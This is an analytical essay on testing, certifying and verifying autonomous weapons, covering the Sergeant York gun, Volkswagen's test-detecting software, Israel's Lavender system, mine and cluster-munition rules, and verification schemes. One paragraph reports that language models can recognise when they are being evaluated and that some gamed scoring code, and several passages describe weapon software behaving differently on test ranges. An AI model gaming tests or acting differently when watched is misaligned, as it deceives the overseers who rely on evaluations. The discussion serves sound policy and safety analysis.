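The Sergeant York was a radar-directed anti-aircraft gun that the US Army wanted quickly. The Army planned to buy 614 of them for about $4 billion, and it started production before completing realistic tests.

Connor (1984), a senior GAO official, told the Senate that the Army had cancelled a seven-month government reliability test because the prototype gun wasn't fit for it. The project manager and the manufacturer, Ford Aerospace, ran a smaller test themselves. To show durability, the Army had planned to fire 15,000 rounds and drive the gun 4,000 miles. The gun fired about 3,600 rounds and broke down so often that it covered less than 300 miles. The data sheet for Congress noted only that there had been fewer events than planned.

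In June 1985 the Army fired the DIVAD gun at remote-controlled fighters and helicopters. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Office Questions Value of DIVAD Gun Tests* (1985), the fighters couldn't manoeuvre and the helicopters couldn't hover, although Soviet aircraft would do both. Ford Aerospace claimed that the gun had destroyed six of seven fighters and all three helicopters. Congressman Denny Smith replied that the Army's video showed the targets making far more than 18 passes. If he was right, the nine claimed kills amounted to 90% of the targets but less than 50% of the passes. Smith also objected to the presence of company employees, though John Krings, the Pentagon's chief tester, said their ability to affect the data was "practically zero".

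The gun met 141 of the 163 contract specifications that the Army tested, according to GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986). The Army judged it significantly better than the weapon it would replace, but Krings's office, which looked at the whole mission, judged it ineffective and unsuitable for combat. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger accepted that evaluation and cancelled the programme in August 1985.

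The warranty covered only the specifications, which Ford Aerospace had to meet under controlled conditions, so the company could have met all 163 and still delivered a gun that failed in battle. GAO attributed the late discovery partly to limited early oversight and to fixed-price purchase options tied to calendar dates, which pressured officials to keep buying.

The outcome depended on an independent tester and a boss willing to listen. Congress created Krings's office by law in 1983, and Hegseth cut the same office in 2025.

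### Software that behaves differently in a test

Volkswagen's diesel software detected laboratory tests from signs such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. Repeating those tests would have kept producing clean results. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the excess pollution by measuring the cars' emissions on ordinary roads, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015.

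A munition could likewise use its map position, raising its engagement cut-off over the army's test range so that it held back from doubtful targets there but attacked them over the farming district. An inspector who read the code might find such a rule, but a neural network could also learn to treat the range differently without anyone writing a rule.

General-purpose AI models can also be difficult to test. Needham and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people. The International AI Safety Report (2026) described this ability as increasingly common. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in 2025 that some had obtained high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code. These findings are weak evidence about a small network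 that only recognises tanks, but they would matter if an army let a general-purpose model choose the munition's targets.

### Lavender and the moving cut-off

+972 Magazine's *'Lavender'* (2024) describes what can happen after a system passes a check. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine that the Lavender software rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Lavender wasn't an autonomous weapon, because people still authorised each strike.

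About two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. They found that it was 90% accurate at identifying affiliation with Hamas, and the army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the evidence behind them. At its peak Lavender marked 37,000 people, so if the sample was representative, it was wrong about roughly 3,700 of them.

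The 90% accuracy figure could hold only for the cut-off score the staff used when they drew the sample. One officer said that on days without targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". If 10,000 people score above the original cut-off and 90% of them are militants, 1,000 people are wrongly marked. If a lower cut-off adds another 10,000 people, of whom 60% are militants, overall accuracy falls to 75% and the number wrongly marked rises to 5,000.

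According to the same officer, the definition of a Hamas operative also changed, and Lavender at times marked police officers and civil defence workers. A wider definition can make a system look more accurate even when the software and the people it puts at risk stay the same. If 80 of 100 marked people are fighters, 10 are civil defence workers and 10 have no connection to Hamas, accuracy is 80% when only fighters count as operatives and 90% when civil defence workers do too.

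The officer defended the system by saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That soldier is a weak standard for human judgment. A better comparison would have been the slower process used in previous wars, when, according to the article, officers cross-checked the evidence on each such target.

The Israeli military rejects this account. Its statement, IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, calls the claim that Lavender selects targets autonomously "completely false". It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says an analyst must identify every target and an authorised officer must approve it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) cites two Israeli academics who also describe such tools as only a preliminary step. One of them says lawyers and commanders sometimes reject the proposed targets.

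Both sides could be partly right, since the military mostly describes its rules and the officers describe what they did. But they contradict each other. In a reply to the *Guardian*, the IDF denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. +972 obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which an Israeli intelligence commander described ranking people by their similarity to known militants and choosing a threshold. The footage supports the claim that the military had such ratings, but the claims about the sample check and the lowered cut-offs depend on the unnamed officers' accounts.

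*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a paper from the London defence think tank RUSI, warns that a low threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate, and says human involvement arguably matters most in setting it. Under a performance standard, lowering the threshold would void the certificate until testers had checked a new sample. An army under pressure to find more targets would be tempted to skip that check.

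### How a certifier comes to side with the manufacturer

Capture occurs when a regulator starts to serve the people it is supposed to check. This can happen without bribery, since a certifier that depends on a manufacturer's engineers to explain the software may gradually adopt their view of what counts as a serious fault.

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX is a well-known recent example of a regulator relying on the company it regulated. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on its behalf, partly because Boeing had more staff and expertise. The aircraft had software that could push its nose down based on data from a single sensor. Boeing made this software much more powerful during development, and the FAA officials who decided on pilot training didn't learn of the change.

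A congressional committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA had delegated too much. It cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents who worked on the FAA's behalf said they felt undue pressure. In 2021 Boeing admitted, in a settlement with prosecutors, that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about the software, although a jury later acquitted one of them.

Delegation isn't foolish in itself, since a regulator that refused all help from manufacturers would understand very little. But weapons certification would have several features that encourage capture:

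- There are few buyers. A certifier that refuses a munition may be refusing its own government's only candidate, and the manufacturer may have no other customer to fall back on.
- There are few manufacturers of major weapons. The Pentagon reported in 2022 that its prime contractors in aerospace and defence had fallen from 51 to 5 since the 1990s. Cheap drones have more makers, so an army can replace a bad munition more easily than a bad fighter jet.
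- People move between the two sides. GAO found that 14 large defence contractors employed more than 1,700 recent former officials of the US defence department in 2019. An official who hopes for such a job has a reason to avoid making enemies.
- Secrecy keeps critics away from the evidence. China grounded the 737 MAX two days before the United States did, and Europe's regulator also acted first. Foreign regulators have no similar power over another country's munition.

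### Which remedies would help

A hidden test set makes it harder for engineers to design for the test. The certifier keeps the images or vehicles secret and limits how often a manufacturer may try. Secrecy alone wouldn't have exposed the problem Shaya found, because the network scored 96.8% on new images of scenes from its training data, so the test vehicles have to stand in new places. Testers should also black out the vehicle in some images. If the munition still reports a tank, it is relying on the background.

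Adversarial testers, whom the certifier pays to make the munition fail, would find weaknesses that an ordinary trial misses. They could park a tractor where tanks usually stand, lay pipes across a hay trailer or fly the munition in from an awkward angle. The certifier can't calculate an error rate from their results, because the testers choose hard cases on purpose and, with enough effort, can probably fool any munition. The certifier should therefore ask how likely each failure is in the certified context. Pipes on a trailer could turn up on any farm, but a paint pattern that took a computer a week to design could not.

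Published failure rates would let outsiders compare the certifier's predictions with what they later find on the ground. The certifier would have to publish every attempt, including failed ones, and state what it counted. The Sergeant York dispute shows how much the failure rate depends on whether testers count targets or passes. Publication also increases the incentive to manipulate the rate, so it works best alongside hidden tests.

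The certifier should write down the definition of a target and the pass mark before testing begins. GAO once identified 26 cases in which the objectives, criteria or plans for a weapon's test were unclear, incomplete or missing beforehand. The certifier should also lock the engagement cut-off, so that lowering it leaves a record and grounds the munition until a retest.

Rules on staff are harder to get right. Banning staff from working for manufacturers for, say, three years after they leave the certifier would reduce the temptation to favor a future employer, but it would also discourage good engineers from joining. Paying staff well and protecting the certifier's budget would help more than the ban alone.

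Testing in new places and locking the cut-off seem the most valuable of these measures, because they address the best-documented failure and the most damaging alleged one. They can't help if ministers ignore the result, as Weinberger could have done by accepting the Army's evaluation of the Sergeant York instead of Krings's.

### Whether human approval decays too

A human control mandate is meant to ensure human judgement, but an inspector can usually observe only that someone pressed a button. An army can therefore comply without anyone exercising judgement, much as a manufacturer can pass a test without building a weapon that performs well in use.

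An officer quoted by +972 Magazine describes how this happened with Lavender. He said officers checked for mistakes at first but came to rely on the system because it was usually right. By the end, he said, he spent about 20 seconds on each person and checked only that the target was a man. That check couldn't protect a civilian man whom Lavender had marked by mistake. The IDF says its rules forbid relying on the tool in this way, but the officers also describe a formal requirement for a human decision, so the existence of a written rule doesn't show how carefully people follow it.

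An operator's overall accuracy won't reveal the decay, because an operator who approves everything is as accurate as the software. A better test is to plant images of tractors among the real recommendations and count how many the operator approves. Airports test screeners this way, by inserting images of guns and knives into X-rays of bags. An operator who approves 45 of 50 planted tractors adds little protection, however long each decision takes.

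Planted images can also fail, because operators learn to recognise them, so testers would have to keep changing them. Supporters of mandatory human control should still welcome such tests, since they otherwise have no way to tell whether operators are using judgement or acting out of habit.

Limits set before launch can become ineffective in a different way. If a munition may search for only an hour, an officer can renew the search every hour without checking what has changed. If officers renewed 500 searches in a row and refused none, either every renewal was justified or nobody was really deciding, and investigators would have to review a sample of them to find out which.

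## Earlier weapons rules with numerical reliability thresholds

States have already tried both setting numerical reliability limits for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions and banning them. The limits concern how reliably a weapon explodes or stops working, not how well it recognises targets, but a performance standard for the loitering munition would raise many of the same problems.

### Percentages for mines

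In 1996 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons amended its protocol on mines to reduce the risk that mines kill civilians years after soldiers lay them. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996) sets two limits for anti-personnel mines that artillery, rockets or aircraft scatter from a distance. No more than 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days.

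If an army scattered 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 could remain after 30 days and up to ten could still work after 120 days. If the main mechanism fails in 10% of mines, the back-up has to disable 99% of those. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one mine in 1,000 still works after 120 days, testers would need to lay nearly 3,000 mines and find none working. The mines only have to be "designed and constructed" to meet the limits, so a government could argue that it had complied even if more mines survived in the field than the limits allow.

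Mines laid by hand must meet the same limits unless soldiers fence, mark and watch the area. Governments could also delay compliance for up to nine years for mines they had already produced. The protocol provides for annual reports and consultation between governments, but gives no state the right to test another's mines.

### The ban on anti-personnel mines

Many governments thought these rules too weak, and in 1997 they adopted the Mine Ban Treaty. It prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of mines "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person", even if they would destroy themselves without fail on the thirtieth day.

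Mines that a soldier sets off by remote control remain legal under the Mine Ban Treaty. Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020) treats this as a precedent for a treaty on autonomous weapons, since a person decides whom the mine hits and when. The Mine Ban Treaty in effect requires human control of one class of weapon, but it sets no limit on how often soldiers may mistake civilians for fighters.

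Human Rights Watch also argues that clear prohibitions are easier to monitor. This is plausible for mines, because a photograph of a newly laid pressure mine is good evidence that someone broke the ban. Checking whether that type of mine meets the 10% limit would require testing a large batch for a month.

### A percentage or a list of features for cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a shell, rocket or bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets. Those that fail to explode, known as duds, can still kill people decades later.

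In July 2008 US Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered that, after 2018, American forces use only cluster munitions that left no more than 1% of their submunitions unexploded "after arming", across the environments they were meant for. Until then, senior commanders could approve the use of older ones. In November 2017, about a year before the limit was due to apply, Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan replaced the policy. Commanders could now keep using the old stock, with no deadline, until enough better munitions were available. New purchases still had to either meet the 1% limit or have advanced safety features.

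The Convention on Cluster Munitions, also from 2008, bans the whole class and sets no percentage. Its definition leaves out weapons that have all of these features:

- fewer than ten explosive submunitions
- a weight of more than four kilograms for each submunition
- submunitions designed to detect and engage a single target
- an electronic self-destruct mechanism in each submunition
- an electronic means of deactivating each one

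The two rules can give different results for the same weapon. The United States considered that the CBU-105, the bomb whose 40 small munitions each find their own vehicle, met its 1% limit, but the convention bans the bomb because it carries too many munitions. The German SMArt 155 artillery shell releases only two munitions that search for vehicles, and qualifies for the exemption. The ICRC counts sensor-fused munitions as autonomous weapons, so the convention accepts a kind of autonomous targeting as a safeguard for civilians, but it doesn't limit how often the sensor may pick the wrong vehicle.

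### The M85 in tests and in Lebanon

Before the convention, some governments wanted to exempt submunitions that failed less than 1% of the time. Their best example was the M85, an Israeli bomblet with a self-destruct fuse that should set it off a few seconds after landing if the main fuse fails. British commanders who used it in Iraq in 2003 assumed a failure rate of 0.74%.

*M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) compares Norwegian test firings with what Israeli M85s left behind in southern Lebanon after the 2006 war. King was a former bomb disposal officer, Dullum worked at Norway's defence research establishment, and Østern worked at Norwegian People's Aid, which clears mines.

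The researchers couldn't get Israel's firing records, so they used shell remains and craters to work out how many bomblets had been fired. Each shell held 49 bomblets and left behind an empty casing, often with a distinct crater, and other parts such as its base. Clearance teams searched for duds on and below the surface and recorded the position of each. The researchers confirmed 19 sites where Israel had used the M85 and studied six in detail. At three of these, the evidence was good enough to calculate a dud rate.

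| Place | Bomblets | Duds | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norway, lower propellant charge | 6,272 | 58 | 0.92% |
| Norway, higher propellant charge | 3,136 | 46 | 1.47% |
| Lebanon, site 804 | At most 196 | 19 | At least 9.6% |
| Lebanon, site 805 | 147 | 17 | 11.5% |
| Lebanon, site 601 Alpha | 49 | 6 | 12.2% |

The M85 failed roughly ten times as often at these sites as in the Norwegian test, where the average was 1.11%. The researchers also left out shells that hadn't opened properly. Including them at site 601 Alpha would have raised the failure rate there to 25%.

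The study acknowledges a bias in the other direction. People reported a site only if they found something unexploded there, so strikes that left no duds were never sampled. If each bomblet had a 1.11% chance of failing, about 58% of shells would leave no duds. Counting only the remaining shells would raise the apparent failure rate to about 2.6%, still far below what the teams found. But eight shells at three sites can't establish an average for the whole war. At another site, a clearance organisation estimated a failure rate of 1.5% to 3% after a partial search and expected a fuller search to find more duds.

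The study doesn't establish exactly why the M85 did so much worse in Lebanon. Norway fired onto flat, hard gravel, which suits impact fuses, but much of the ground in Lebanon was hard too. More powerful charges make a shell spin faster and damage more fuses, and nobody outside the Israeli army knew which charges its crews had used. The bomblets fired in Lebanon were also six or seven years older than Norway's.

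The Norwegian test hardly tried out the self-destruct fuse. Almost every bomblet that armed itself exploded on the gravel, so the self-destruct fuse had to work in only 35 of 9,408 cases, and it failed in nine of those 35. Both fuses also relied on the same detonator, so a faulty detonator could disable both.

The result also depended on what counted as a dud. The manufacturer claimed a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, counting only duds that had fully armed. By that measure the Norwegian result was about 0.1%, because only nine of the 104 duds were armed. The researchers estimated about 5% for Lebanon. The words "after arming" in the American policy would permit similar counting. But unarmed duds can explode too. When Norwegian engineers put 93 unarmed M85s in cement mixers to imitate rough handling, 18 detonated.

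A lower failure rate is still worth having. The UN's mine action centre thought about a quarter of the roughly four million submunitions fired into southern Lebanon had failed, leaving perhaps a million duds. At the M85's rate of about 10%, 400,000 would have failed. Even a 1% rate would have left 40,000 duds. A low rate can also encourage an army to fire more. King and colleagues cite Human Rights Watch's complaint that the promise of a low failure rate had "lulled" British forces in Iraq into taking less care.

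### How the rules held up

The table compares the results, using Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), figures on cluster munitions from the Danish aid agency DanChurchAid, and the United Nations' *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*.

| Rule | Who accepted it | What they destroyed | What happened under pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mine percentages, 1996 | 106 states | No duty to destroy stocks | Still in force, with no inspections |
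| Mine ban, 1997 | 162 states | More than 55 million mines | Five states left, and Ukraine used mines |
| US 1% policy, 2008 | One state | Older munitions stayed available | Replaced before the limit applied |
| Cluster munition ban, 2008 | 112 states | 1.49 million munitions, with 179 million submunitions | One state left |

Both bans led states to destroy far more weapons than the percentage limits did. No party to the cluster munition ban has used the weapon since the ban was adopted, according to JURIST's *Human Rights Watch calls on nations to strengthen cluster munitions ban*. But the United States, Russia and China never joined either ban, and many states that did may have had little need for the weapons. Norway is a counterexample, because cluster munitions made up 40% of its artillery ammunition. It had its own 1% limit, and after its stockpile narrowly failed the 2006 test, the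 government kept a moratorium in place and later hosted the signing of the ban.

Support for the bans weakened further after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Lithuania left the cluster munition convention in March 2025, the first state to do so, according to Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). In the summer of 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, citing regional security. Their withdrawals took effect over the following winter. Poland wants to buy almost 15 million mines, and Finland plans to start producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

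A state can't leave the mine ban treaty during a war, because withdrawal requires six months' notice and doesn't take effect if the state is at war when that period ends. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it would "suspend" the treaty until its war with Russia was over. Human Rights Watch considers this unlawful and says that Ukraine has since produced, acquired and used new mines, including some delivered by drone. Several governments have objected, but they have no practical way to make Ukraine stop.

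The US defence department could abandon its 1% limit much more easily, by issuing a memo with no notice period. When it began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023, it said the shells it had chosen had dud rates of no more than 2.35%. Norwegian People's Aid estimates from its clearance work that the rate is 20% or more for two submunitions of the type involved (*NPA's reactions to the US transfer of cluster munitions to Ukraine*). In August 2026 the government told Congress about a planned delivery of nearly 50,000 more American-made cluster munitions, according to Handicap International's *Streubomben Monitor 2026* (2026).

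Governments gave up both bans and percentage limits when they thought they needed the weapons, so these cases don't show that bans always last longer. But leaving a treaty was slower and more public than dropping a policy, and Poland and Finland had to start buying or producing mines again because the treaty had required them to destroy their stocks. The American policy kept the old munitions in service until the deadline, so the United States could drop the limit without preparation.

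The percentages still matter as a fallback because Ukraine and the five states that left the mine ban had also joined Amended Protocol II. If Poland laid 15 million mines outside guarded areas and the mines only just met the limits, 1.5 million could remain after a month and 15,000 could still work after 120 days.

Photographs have exposed many of the apparent breaches. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) draws its evidence of new Ukrainian use partly from images on social media. Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge* (2026) reports that open-source researchers found pictures suggesting that American aircraft had scattered antivehicle mines in Iran in March 2026. The Mine Ban Treaty does not cover such mines, but the case illustrates that a photograph may show the type of mine and where it landed, but not what share of the batch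 will still be live a month later.

### What carries over to autonomous weapons

The M85 shows the risk of relying on test results. It is a mechanical bomblet that doesn't have to recognise anything, and no enemy was trying to make it fail. Norway tested more than 9,000 of them and was open about the result. The failure rate can still be about ten times higher in war, so a certifier shouldn't assume that the loitering munition will perform as well over the farming district as it did in tests. The factor of ten can't be applied to the loitering munition, because it comes from one bomblet in one war.

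The method the researchers used to discover the gap would be much harder to repeat with the loitering munition. A dud stays where it fell, and anyone trained to recognise an M85 can agree that it failed. The researchers could also tell from the casings how many bomblets the army had fired. After the loitering munition hits a bus, investigators may find the wreck, but they have to work out whether the software misidentified the bus as a tank, attacked a tank beside it or did what a commander intended. The tractors that the munition correctly ignored leave no trace, and the engagement log that would record them belongs to the army that launched it.

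A human control mandate would also be harder to monitor than the mine ban, even if its wording were just as clear. Someone who examines a mine can usually see whether a tripwire or a soldier's remote control sets it off. But two loitering munitions could differ only in software, with one waiting for an operator's approval and the other attacking by itself. An army could switch between the two with an update, and the wreckage might look the same.

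The American limit also depended on better munitions being ready by 2018, and the Pentagon didn't have enough of them. A performance standard would have the same weakness if it let armies use uncertified munitions until certified ones became available.

The convention's list of features may be the most useful model for drafters, because an inspector with a captured munition can count and weigh its parts. A rule for loitering munitions could limit warhead size and restrict fuel to what a 20-minute search requires. A munition with less fuel would pass fewer tractors that it could mistake for tanks, and a smaller warhead would endanger fewer people nearby when the munition made a mistake, though neither limit would make it better at telling the two vehicles apart.

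## What one state could verify about another's weapons

An army that followed either rule would want to know whether its enemy did too. Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, thought verification should reveal any militarily significant violation in time for the other side to respond and deny the violator the benefit. Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, applies this test to military AI and adds that weaker checks can still discourage cheating.

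Nuclear inspectors can sometimes meet Nitze's test with an instrument. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the similar-looking SS-25. Inspectors distinguished them by measuring their neutron emissions, since the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that AI has no equivalent measurement. Two loitering munitions that differ only in their software look and weigh the same.

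### What an inspector would have to see

To check compliance with a performance standard, an inspector from a rival state would need the test data, the human baseline, the certified context, the engagement cut-off, and evidence that the munitions in the depot run the software that passed. Watching the war wouldn't be enough. If tests predicted one wrongful strike in 200 attacks, a wrongful strike on a bus would be consistent with full compliance, and the enemy can't calculate the actual rate because it doesn't know how many attacks the army has made.

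A mandate for human approval of each strike is simpler than a performance standard, because a single unapproved strike is a breach. But an observer on the ground couldn't tell that strike from an approved one. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, warned that a software switch could be enough to make a remotely operated weapon autonomous.

They expected that the large programmes needed to develop and test such weapons would be hard to conceal. That seems doubtful for the loitering munition, because an army could openly develop and test its recognition software as an aid to operators. Silent trials, in which the software runs alongside human operators without firing, would leave the army with a tested autonomous mode ready to switch on.

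The last two rows of the table are rough estimates.

| | Performance standard | Approval of each strike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What an inspector observes | Test records, software version, cut-off and certified context | Who gave the command to fire, and what that person saw |
| Access needed | Test ranges, software and munition stocks | Control stations and records of individual attacks |
| Time needed to break out | Minutes to lower the cut-off, perhaps a day to load untested software | Minutes, if the munition already has an autonomous mode |
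| Chance of detecting a breach | Low, because even a compliant munition makes some wrongful strikes | Low without secure records, perhaps fair with them |

### Capability, purpose and source code

According to the UN transcript, the chair of the UN expert group said on the last evening of its September 2026 session that its characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function. The group had considered wording based on purpose but had not adopted it.

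This closes a loophole, since a government can't exempt the munition by calling it remotely operated if it can also attack by itself. But it makes an inspector's job harder. One good piece of evidence can show that a munition attacked by itself, but showing that it can't do so requires ruling out every hidden mode, which Gubrud and Altmann consider virtually impossible. The chair's explanation also leaves open whether a munition is "capable" if it would need only one update to attack by itself.

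He also distinguished between attacking a particular formation that planners have identified and choosing only a class of targets, such as armoured vehicles, from which the weapon finds its own. Choosing a particular formation can apparently take a weapon outside the characterisation, but choosing only a class doesn't. The same bomb could therefore count as autonomous or not depending on what the planners knew, which an inspector can't determine from the wreckage.

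Türkiye then said that nothing in the final report should be read as requiring states to share proprietary technologies, source code or training data. Türkiye exports armed drones, and other exporters would probably take the same view. If states withheld this material, inspectors could not read the software or check which images engineers had used to train it. But inspectors would learn more by testing the software anyway, because reading a neural network's code reveals little about how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank.

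The final report also dropped its references to traceability and explainability, according to Human Rights Watch. Governments that want secure records of attacks will have to argue for them again.

### Sealed records of human decisions

Gubrud and Altmann propose checking each attack afterwards instead of trying to prove what the weapon can't do. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, updates the scheme. For a remotely operated drone, it would work like this:

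1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and the commander.
2. Software computes a hash of the recording, a short code that would come out differently if anyone altered even one bit. A "glass box", a device whose design is open to everyone, stores the code and the time.
3. The station sends the code to a second glass box on the drone, which also records when the weapon fired.
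4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation collect the codes, which reveal nothing about the attack. The army keeps the recordings.
5. Months later, the organisation asks for some of the recordings, which it chooses at random or because someone has raised doubts. It computes the codes again and compares them.

A match shows that nobody has changed the recording since the army sealed it, but the recording could have been misleading from the start. An army could let software choose the targets and have a soldier press a button whenever a light came on. The video would still show a screen, a pair of hands and a command. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove a command was a particular person's action. Reviewers could check how long the soldier had to decide and how often he refused a target, but an army could stage refusals too.

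Whistleblowers might expose this kind of fraud more easily than devices would. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says whistleblower programmes are likely to be a key part of verification. Many soldiers would know that a control room was fake, but only a few engineers might know that someone had lowered a cut-off. However, a soldier who reports his own army in wartime takes a serious risk.

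The scheme is weaker for loitering munitions because they destroy themselves. Altmann proposes that such a weapon send its data to the control station before impact, and that the station compute both codes. The same people would then hold both records, so neither would be an independent check on the other.

An army could also use munitions that it never registered. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes a similar weakness in nuclear inspections, which focused on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The side under attack can help detect unregistered munitions, because it knows when it was hit and can ask whether a code exists for that moment. In a large war, the time of a strike is not enough to expose an unregistered munition. An army that makes 5,000 strikes a day produces a code about every 17 seconds, so there will nearly always be a code close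 to the time of the hit. Gubrud (2014), in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, raises the possibility of also tying records to places, which would solve much of this problem.

Altmann lists signs that should prompt a request for recordings, such as reactions that seem too fast for a person, or a swarm that splits into more groups than a realistic number of operators could control. A slow munition circling over the farming district would show neither sign.

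The scheme is weakest where communications are jammed. Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* points out that autonomous weapons can in theory keep working where the link to the operator is lost. A compliant army would have to hold fire there, so it would be most tempted to cheat where it could no longer transmit a record. Altmann says researchers still need to study cheating and countermeasures systematically.

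The same boxes could support a performance standard by sealing each munition's engagement log. Inspectors could then find out whether a munition that hit a bus was running certified software at its certified setting.

### Software fingerprints

Mittelsteadt would apply hashes to the software. Inspectors would record the hash of the approved program and compare it with the hashes of the software on munitions they picked later. If one munition in 20 had altered software, checking 59 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. That many checks is feasible, since the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026).

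A software fingerprint shows whether the software has changed but doesn't measure how well it works, so it supports a performance standard only if inspectors trust the original test. An army could defeat the check by loading different software after the inspectors leave, or by building a munition that presents the approved program for inspection while running another. A legitimate update, such as one that helps the munition recognise tanks under tarpaulins, also changes the fingerprint, and inspectors can't tell from the new one whether the update added an autonomous mode as well.

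To verify human control, Mittelsteadt would have inspectors examine only the subsystem that releases the weapon and trace where its commands come from. Navigation and the operating system would stay secret. If the command to fire can come only by radio from a control station, software aboard the munition can't give it. Mittelsteadt expects that armies would have to redesign many weapons to allow such inspections.

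But a computer at the control station could send the command instead of a person. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) argues that a drone built for direct human control needs a new review if an army reconfigures it to take firing instructions from a separate computer. Inspectors would therefore also have to keep examining the control station.

Mittelsteadt's other checks suit large drones better than cheap munitions. Inspectors could look for specialised AI chips, but he accepts that ordinary processors may be enough for small drones. A sensor could also monitor a running computer's electromagnetic emissions and report unfamiliar patterns. Researchers using a similar method detected malware more than 99% of the time. But ageing circuits and nearby jammers also change the emissions, so the sensor might raise many false alarms in a war.

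### Joint trials on an agreed range

Two rivals could test their munitions together, with each side supplying some of the vehicles. This is the most natural check on a performance standard, because visitors could count the mistakes without reading any software. They would learn only how those munitions performed on that range that week. The owner might bring specially prepared munitions, so the visitors should pick them at random from the army's stock and record their fingerprints. The software might still detect that it was on the range and operate more cautiously there, much as Volkswagen's cars detected laboratory tests and lowered their emissions.

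A larger obstacle is that inspections could show a rival how to defeat the weapon. If inspectors learned that a munition ignores tanks under tarpaulins, the rival would cover its tanks. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that access which reassures a rival can also reveal weaknesses for it to exploit. Daley is writing about agreements on large AI computing clusters, but the conflict seems sharper for weapons, because the error rates that inspectors need are also what an enemy most wants to know.

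Observers would learn less about human control from trials. Altmann wants states to accept observers at military exercises, and they could ask the army to cut the radio link to a munition in mid-flight. A munition that still attacked would have an autonomous mode, but one that turned back might have the same mode switched off during the exercise.

Rivals could begin technical work before they agree on a treaty. Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing concepts that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's verification system. Recognition software would change many times in two decades, so weapons experts would have to work much faster.

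### Proving a score without revealing the software

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An army might use one to show that its software made no more than 12 mistakes on 1,950 images of civilian vehicles. It would first publish a hash of the software to fix the version. Inspectors would then supply images that the army had never seen, and the army would run the software on them and produce a proof that this version had achieved the result.

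This proposal fits a performance standard better than the others, and it would respect Türkiye's objection to sharing source code. But *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that earlier proofs of this type don't hide a model's architecture (how its parts fit together), which developers often treat as highly sensitive. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative doubts that industry's verification tools will protect secrets to the standard states demand in arms control.

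Even a perfect proof would cover only one program and one set of images. It couldn't show that the munitions in the depot run that program, or that the images resemble what a munition's camera would record over the farming district in October. A rival that chose the images could also use the test to gather intelligence. For example, it could submit 1,000 pictures of tanks under tarpaulins and learn from the score whether tarpaulins hide tanks from the program. A neutral body could choose the images and report only a pass or a fail, provided both sides trusted it.

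### Limits that outsiders can see

*Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) suggests that states could regulate what others can observe, such as a weapon's size, weight, payload or behaviour. The INF Treaty set a precedent by banning ground-launched missiles of certain ranges whether they carried nuclear or conventional warheads. Inspectors could therefore count missiles without working out what each was meant to carry.

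A treaty could forbid armies to use loitering munitions in cities, against people on foot, or outside a declared area. A strike in a city leaves wreckage and witnesses, and often a video. Inspectors wouldn't need to measure the weapon's error rate, since one deliberate strike of a forbidden kind would be a breach, and they could do much of their work without entering the army's depots. An army could still break the rule in minutes, but repeated breaches would be hard to hide.

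This works only if the limit covers every munition of that type. If operators could still fly the same munition into a city by remote control, inspectors would have to find out who or what had chosen the target. Armies would therefore have to give up some lawful uses of remotely controlled weapons. Altmann thinks a ban on all armed uncrewed vehicles would be easiest to verify, because bomb bays and gun mounts are visible. But he doesn't expect the around 40 countries that already have armed drones to give them up soon.

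Some visible limits are easier to check than others. A munition aimed at a parked lorry may kill a soldier standing beside it, and the crater won't show which was the target. Repeated strikes on single people in open fields would be better evidence that an army was targeting people with the munition.

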